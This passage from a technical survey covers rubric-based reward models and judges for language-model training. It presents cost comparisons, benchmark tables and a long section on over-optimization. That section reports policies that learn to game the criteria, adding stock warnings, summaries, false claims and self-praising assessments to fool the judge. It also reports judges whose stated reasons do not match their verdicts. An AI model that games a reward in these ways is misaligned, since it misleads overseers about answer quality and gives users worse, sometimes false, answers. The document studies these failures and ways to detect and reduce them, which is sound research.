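Criteria can also reward surface features. Of the 159 coding criteria in SVR's bank, 118 concern format, such as putting code in a marked block, because preferences in the training data often depended on presentation. In one RubricBench case, a user asked for a polished version of a Chinese self-introduction, but SVR's criteria about bullet points and coherence favoured a list of suggestions over the rewritten text. Unlike with a scalar model, a developer can read the bank, find the criterion about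 bullet points and remove it.

### Verdicts a person can check and correct

Checking a judge's verdict is useful only if the stated reasons are sound and the verdict follows from them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tests the first condition by comparing a judge's reasons with those of human annotators. A language model splits each annotator's explanation into points, then matches them one to one with the judge's five main reasons. The score is the share of human points matched, and the best models reached only about 40%.

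In one example, the task was to write an advertisement of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. People preferred the second answer because the first exceeded the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3 gave both reasons. The smaller o3-mini also correctly chose the second answer, but its explanation was misleading because it praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without counting the characters.

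Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The match with human reasons fell from 25.1% to 21.1% overall, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. When the reward also required reasons that matched the human ones, the match rose to 37.2% and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Accuracy also improved. The larger of the two models tested averaged 84.6% across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 80.3% after training on verdicts alone.

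Matching human reasons does not prove that the judge based its verdict on them. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model's verdicts contradicted its explanations. Sun and colleagues found a similar inconsistency with human criteria. On one coding problem, the first six criteria tied and the seventh slightly favoured one answer, but the judge chose the other.

With a fixed formula such as SVR's, the marks determine the verdict. The judge may still pick an answer first and then adjust its marks to fit, especially when it marks all the criteria in one call. C2's experiments showed that replacing good criteria with poor ones changes verdicts across a dataset, but this doesn't confirm the explanation for any single verdict. To test an individual explanation, a developer could reverse the deciding criterion and see whether the verdict changes as expected.

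Correcting the criteria does not always help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that safety judges are still sensitive to a criterion's wording, so even a sensible edit needs testing against labelled examples. The judge can also fail with good criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three judges applied physicians' criteria to 50 medical decisions. Two came within 6 points of the physicians' level of agreement, and the third was 24.6 points below it, with a wide margin of error.

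### Cost in calls and time

A scalar model reads each answer once and outputs a number without generating text. The compute the other methods need depends mainly on how often they write criteria. RRD, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones, writes them most often.

| Method | Preparation | Cost of judging one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar Skywork on Qwen3-8B | Training on 26 million pairs with 64 GPUs | One pass over each answer |
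| SPCT | About 35 hours on 128 GPUs | One written evaluation, or up to 32 with voting |
| SVR | About 20 GPU-hours | One judging call |
| Skill | One to two hours on one or two GPUs | One judging call with a longer prompt |
| Self-written criteria | None | Two calls |
| RRD | None | About 260 calls to build the criteria, then the judging |

Counting calls understates how much more computation and time generative models need than scalar models. SVR's standard judge has 120 billion parameters and writes a verdict on each criterion, while the scalar model in Sun's comparison has 8 billion and generates no text. Even Rubric-RM, which was faster than most generative judges, needed over a second per prompt. Liu and colleagues name slowness as the main obstacle to using SPCT's model in large-scale reinforcement learning. Running eight evaluations in parallel adds little waiting time but takes about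 eight times the computation of running one.

The figure for RRD comes from Sun's reproduction. For RubricBench's 1,147 pairs, the reproduction needed 9,176 sampled answers, about 15,000 calls to write and split criteria, and 273,232 judgments of those answers. RRD has to repeat this process for every new prompt.

### When to use each approach

A scalar model is the better choice when a developer has many reliable labels for the intended kind of prompt and must score answers in bulk. The case for using one is strongest for safety, where Skywork scored 95.7% and 96.7% on the two RewardBench tests, and for answers with verifiable correctness, where the scalar model led in DeepSeek's comparison. If a program can check the answer, it is a better choice than either kind of model.

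Criteria are more useful when prompts contain many explicit requirements, when standards change often, or when someone has to justify individual verdicts. A developer with few labels should first measure how well a strong judge performs without criteria, because self-written criteria often make it worse. If the developer has about a hundred labelled cases for a stable type of task, trying a skill takes few resources. A learned bank such as SVR's suits a broader mix of prompts if the training pairs cover every important type, including refusals.

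The two approaches can also be combined. SPCT, for example, uses a scalar meta reward model to filter written evaluations. To save compute, a system could use a scalar model for most comparisons and send prompts with precise instructions to a judge with criteria, since SVR's advantage on the general benchmarks was largest on those prompts.

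## Training a language model on the resulting reward

Developers can train a policy with DPO on pairs of sampled answers ranked by the reward model, or with online reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores every answer. Policies trained on generated criteria usually improve on standard benchmarks. But with longer training, they can learn to satisfy the criteria or the judge while their answers get worse.

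### Labelling pairs for DPO

To train a policy with Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues sample two answers to each prompt. The generator writes one set of criteria, and the judge uses it to compare the answers in both orders. They keep a pair only if the same answer wins both times, then train the policy on the kept pairs with DPO. They can also repeat the process with new answers from the improved policy, a method they call iterative DPO.

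Kawabata and Sugawara have the policy write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and their reward model, C2, picks between them in a knockout tournament. This takes seven comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair would take 28.

### Rubric-ARM's online reward

Online reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer, but Rubric-ARM's judge can only compare two. Xu and colleagues therefore compare every sample with the same opponent, the policy's greedy answer to the prompt. The judge sees each sample and the greedy answer in both orders, under one criteria set:

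R = ½ · [1(sample wins when shown first) + 1(sample wins when shown second)]

Suppose the policy samples four answers, and GRPO turns their rewards into training values:

| Sample | Shown first | Shown second | Reward | GRPO value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wins | Wins | 1 | +1.51 |
| 2 | Wins | Loses | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| 3 | Loses | Loses | 0 | −0.90 |
| 4 | Loses | Loses | 0 | −0.90 |

Scoring ten samples takes 20 judge calls, whereas comparing every pair in both orders would take 90. The scheme also limits the damage from position bias. If a judge always chose the first answer, every sample would score 0.5, and the group would give GRPO no training signal rather than a misleading one.

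The reward is coarse, though, because two samples that both beat the greedy answer get the same score even if one is much better. The greedy answer also changes as the policy trains, so the average reward can stay near 0.5 whether the answers are improving or getting worse.

### Results with Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM

Liu et al. and Xu et al. each trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and tested it on IFEval, which covers requirements that a program can check, and on InfoBench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. In the last two, a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. The table gives the versions that adjust for style and length.

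| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | InfoBench | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Checklist feedback | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 59.5 | 42.5 |
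| Rubric-ARM, iterative DPO | 80.8 | 85.0 | 58.9 | 44.0 |

Rubric-RM's clearest advantage is on IFEval, where training with it raised the policy's score by 2.2 points, whereas Skywork and ArmoRM, which do not write criteria, lowered the score. Similarly, criteria improved judge accuracy most for explicit requirements. Rubric-RM's training data also included program-checked instructions similar to IFEval's.

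Its results elsewhere are less decisive. Skywork did slightly better on length-controlled AlpacaEval and led on Arena-Hard without style control (55.1 versus 52.9). On InfoBench, checklist feedback led with its published score of 84.1, but Liu and colleagues got 81.5 when they tested the same policy. That discrepancy is larger than most of the differences between methods on InfoBench. Liu and colleagues took most of the baseline scores from the checklist paper instead of retraining those policies.

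They trained a separate policy for medicine and tested it on HealthBench, where a judge grades answers to health questions against physicians' criteria. Training with Rubric-RM raised the score from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 for ArmoRM and 22.7 for RM-R1-7B. ArmoRM, which does not write criteria, achieved about 40% of Rubric-RM's gain.

Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM for online training with GRPO. The policy's average score on IFEval, IFBench and AlpacaEval rose from 46.8 to 55.4. A policy trained the same way with RM-R1 reached 52.3. Online training may not be worth the extra computation here, because the iterative DPO policy averages about 54.7 on the same tests. Longer answers probably explain part of the online gain. The policy's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 22.7 points, from 33.5% to 56.2%, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 8.6 points.

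### Results with C2

Kawabata and Sugawara's comparison is better controlled because they trained C2 and an ordinary reasoning judge from the same base model on the same 5,000 preference pairs. They then used each to select answers for DPO.

| Reward model | Tulu3-8B, AlpacaEval | Tulu3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 12.8 | 13.3 | 37.4 | 70.1 |
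| Reasoning judge without criteria | 19.0 | 21.3 | 38.2 | 71.8 |
| C2 | 25.0 | 26.8 | 40.9 | 74.6 |

The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates, and the Arena-Hard scores are style-controlled. C2's lead over the ordinary judge is 6.0 and 5.5 points with Tulu3, but only 2.7 and 2.8 with Qwen3. C2's advantage in preference accuracy was similar for both models, so it doesn't explain the difference. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that Qwen3's earlier training made its answers less varied, so choosing well among eight of them gains less. Qwen3 also started with much higher scores, especially on Arena-Hard.

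Unlike the test of preference accuracy, the policy experiment did not give the ordinary judge extra votes to match C2's computation.

### Rewarding a policy directly on criteria

A developer can also skip the trained reward model, have a language model write criteria for each prompt, and reward the policy for meeting them. Viswanathan and colleagues did this with checklist feedback, which uses checklist scores to decide which of two answers DPO should prefer. In their experiments, training on labels from an AI judge lowered the policy's IFEval score to 75.2, while checklist feedback raised it to 78.6. In Xu's tests, repeating DPO with checklist feedback brought the score to 79.5, the same as one round with Rubric-RM.

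Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses criteria in online reinforcement learning, either by having the judge score the whole list at once or by adding up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted formula gives negative weights to criteria that describe errors. The total is divided by the sum of the positive weights, then limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the positive weights are 3, 1 and 1, and an error has a weight of −2, an answer that meets the first two criteria but makes the error scores (3 + 1 − 2) / 5 = 0.4.

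On a creative writing benchmark, a policy trained with Rubrics as Rewards scored 38.8, and one trained with Rubric-ARM and DPO scored 39.0. The comparison is rough because Xu and colleagues took the 38.8 from another paper, but it gives little reason to prefer a trained reward model for creative writing.

The effect of criteria quality is clearer in Yang and colleagues' test of RubricArmor, which searches for bad answers that pass the criteria. They wrote criteria for 2,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used the share of criteria each answer met as the reward for GRPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

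| Criteria | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 15.6 | 28.9 | 40.0 |
| Written directly from the prompt | 18.2 | 30.2 | 41.7 |
| Chasing the Tail | 22.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| RubricArmor | 24.3 | 33.6 | 42.4 |

Chasing the Tail, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, refines criteria by comparing good answers. Both kinds of refined criteria beat the direct ones for every policy, though by less than a point for Qwen3-4B, the strongest policy. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. Chasing the Tail led slightly in the other two, the raw win rates of Qwen2.5-7B, but fell behind once the tests adjusted for length and style, so its criteria may have encouraged longer or more heavily formatted answers.

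Chen and colleagues did not train a policy on GenRubric's criteria. Their evidence is agreement with expert rankings, which does not show how reliable the criteria remain when a policy learns to exploit them.

### How a policy exploits criteria

Over-optimization happens when a policy keeps raising its reward after the reward has stopped tracking quality. Suppose the prompt is again about the health benefits of exercise, and the criteria, all with equal weight, are:

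1. It names at least three distinct benefits.
2. It explains how each benefit comes about.
3. It includes a warning for people with medical conditions.
4. It ends with a summary.

The policy samples three answers:

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | GRPO value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three real benefits in one sentence | 1 | 0.25 | −1.07 |
| B: the same benefits, correctly explained | 1, 2 | 0.50 | −0.27 |
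| C: ten benefits with explanations, two of them false, plus a stock warning and a summary | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | +1.34 |

Training makes C more likely and B less likely, although B is the better answer for most readers. Each criterion is reasonable, but none requires the claims to be true.

Adding "each benefit has medical support" as a fifth criterion changes the rewards to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but C still scores highest because the warning and the summary make up for the false claims. If the judge overlooks those claims, C gets 1.0. Making the fifth criterion mandatory would reverse the result, but only if the judge can recognise a false medical claim.

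When a stock warning and a summary earn points, the policy can learn to add them to every answer. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that general criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts. A shortcut that satisfies one of them is therefore rewarded on all those prompts.

### What the training curves look like

The training judge's reward keeps rising despite the problem, so a developer needs a second measure that the policy is not trained on to detect it. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for Qwen3-8B. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to questions from a different dataset.

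On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

A constant difference in leniency between the judges could explain the gap, but not why one curve falls while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might still change as the policy's style changes. Answers from late in training also became less varied and more like templates, which supports the explanation that the policy was exploiting the weaker judge.

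Mahmoud and colleagues measured the same process one criterion at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that three stronger models all rejected. For example, if an answer newly passes ten equally weighted criteria and all three models reject the same four, the rate is 40%.

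| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, most of the late progress on medical prompts was therefore false. The rate rose by a similar amount when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters. Part of the rise could occur without exploitation, because once a policy has met the easy criteria, more of its new passes will be random errors by the judge. HealthBench scores are separate evidence that quality fell. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

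In ordinary training, several of the judge's biases may affect the reward at once, and nobody knows in advance which one the policy will exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the judge a known bias so they can identify when the policy starts to exploit it and test whether an AI agent can detect that moment from the training logs.

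### When the judge is right and the criteria are incomplete

A better judge can't enforce a requirement that is missing from the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one. Judges from the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without criteria.

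On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Some users want longer answers, so how much the drop in conciseness matters is partly a matter of taste, but the drop in correctness is harder to excuse. However, all these ratings come from language models, and the researchers trained only one policy in each setting.

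The balance of the criteria may be a cause. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and under 9% was on criteria about correctness or things to avoid. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and an experiment that changed the balance of the criteria would be a stronger test.

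It also makes the same policy's good HealthBench result harder to interpret. HealthBench also grades answers against criteria, and about three quarters of the weight is on criteria that reward including something. A policy that has learned to include more can therefore score higher on HealthBench while its answers get worse overall.

### A stronger judge, or an earlier stop

A stronger judge helps most when the judge is the weak point. In Mahmoud's experiments, GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false passes as GPT-OSS-120B. Without criteria, the panel's rating of overall quality also fell less with the stronger judge, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical prompts and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science prompts. But the judge has to grade every sampled answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

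A cheaper option is to train with the weak judge and stop before quality falls. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this that needs no judge, called the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the criteria in view. The researchers then calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the criteria:

gap = average of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt, criteria)]

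Both log-probabilities are averages per token. If they are −0.9 without the criteria and −0.6 with them, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward was still rising long after that peak.

The gap can't show whether criteria are missing, because it only measures the policy against the policy's own attempts to satisfy the existing criteria. With GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until the end of training, although the panel preferred the untrained policy when judging without criteria.

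### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout makes it harder for a policy to rely on any one criterion. At each step, it removes a random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward, keeping at least three. It scores all answers to the prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable.

In the exercise example with five criteria, a step that dropped the warning and the summary would give B a reward of 1.0 and C only 0.67. Averaged over all ten possible selections of three criteria, however, C gets 0.8 and B 0.6, the same as with all five criteria. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout changes only the scale of the average training signal. Its effect comes from the noise it adds, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

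The results with Qwen3-8B fit this analysis. The table gives the stronger judge's scores.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science questions, stopping training at the peak without dropout would give a policy that scores 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is more useful when developers can't run the evaluations needed to find the peak. It requires no extra judge calls and barely changes the training reward.

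Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together in only 12.5% of steps. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, so all three disappear in 50% of steps. This variant further improved the stronger judge's score.

### Changing the criteria

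When the criteria omit something important, changing them is the more direct remedy. RubricArmor and Chasing the Tail do this before training. However, RubricArmor's attacker has to guess what the policy will learn to exploit. The published comparison also covers only the trained policies' benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether quality starts to fall later with the repaired criteria.

Developers can also add penalties for tricks, but only for those that someone has already noticed. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, He and colleagues (2025) found in their AdvancedIF project that policies were adding long assessments of their own answers to fool the judge, and wrote criteria against this.

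OnlineRubrics, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers, so the new criteria can cover habits that the policy did not have at the start. In the scores that Xu and colleagues collected for Qwen2.5-7B, OnlineRubrics raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 55.0%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the scores come from different papers, but they suggest that the policy gained largely by writing longer answers and that the new criteria did not prevent this.
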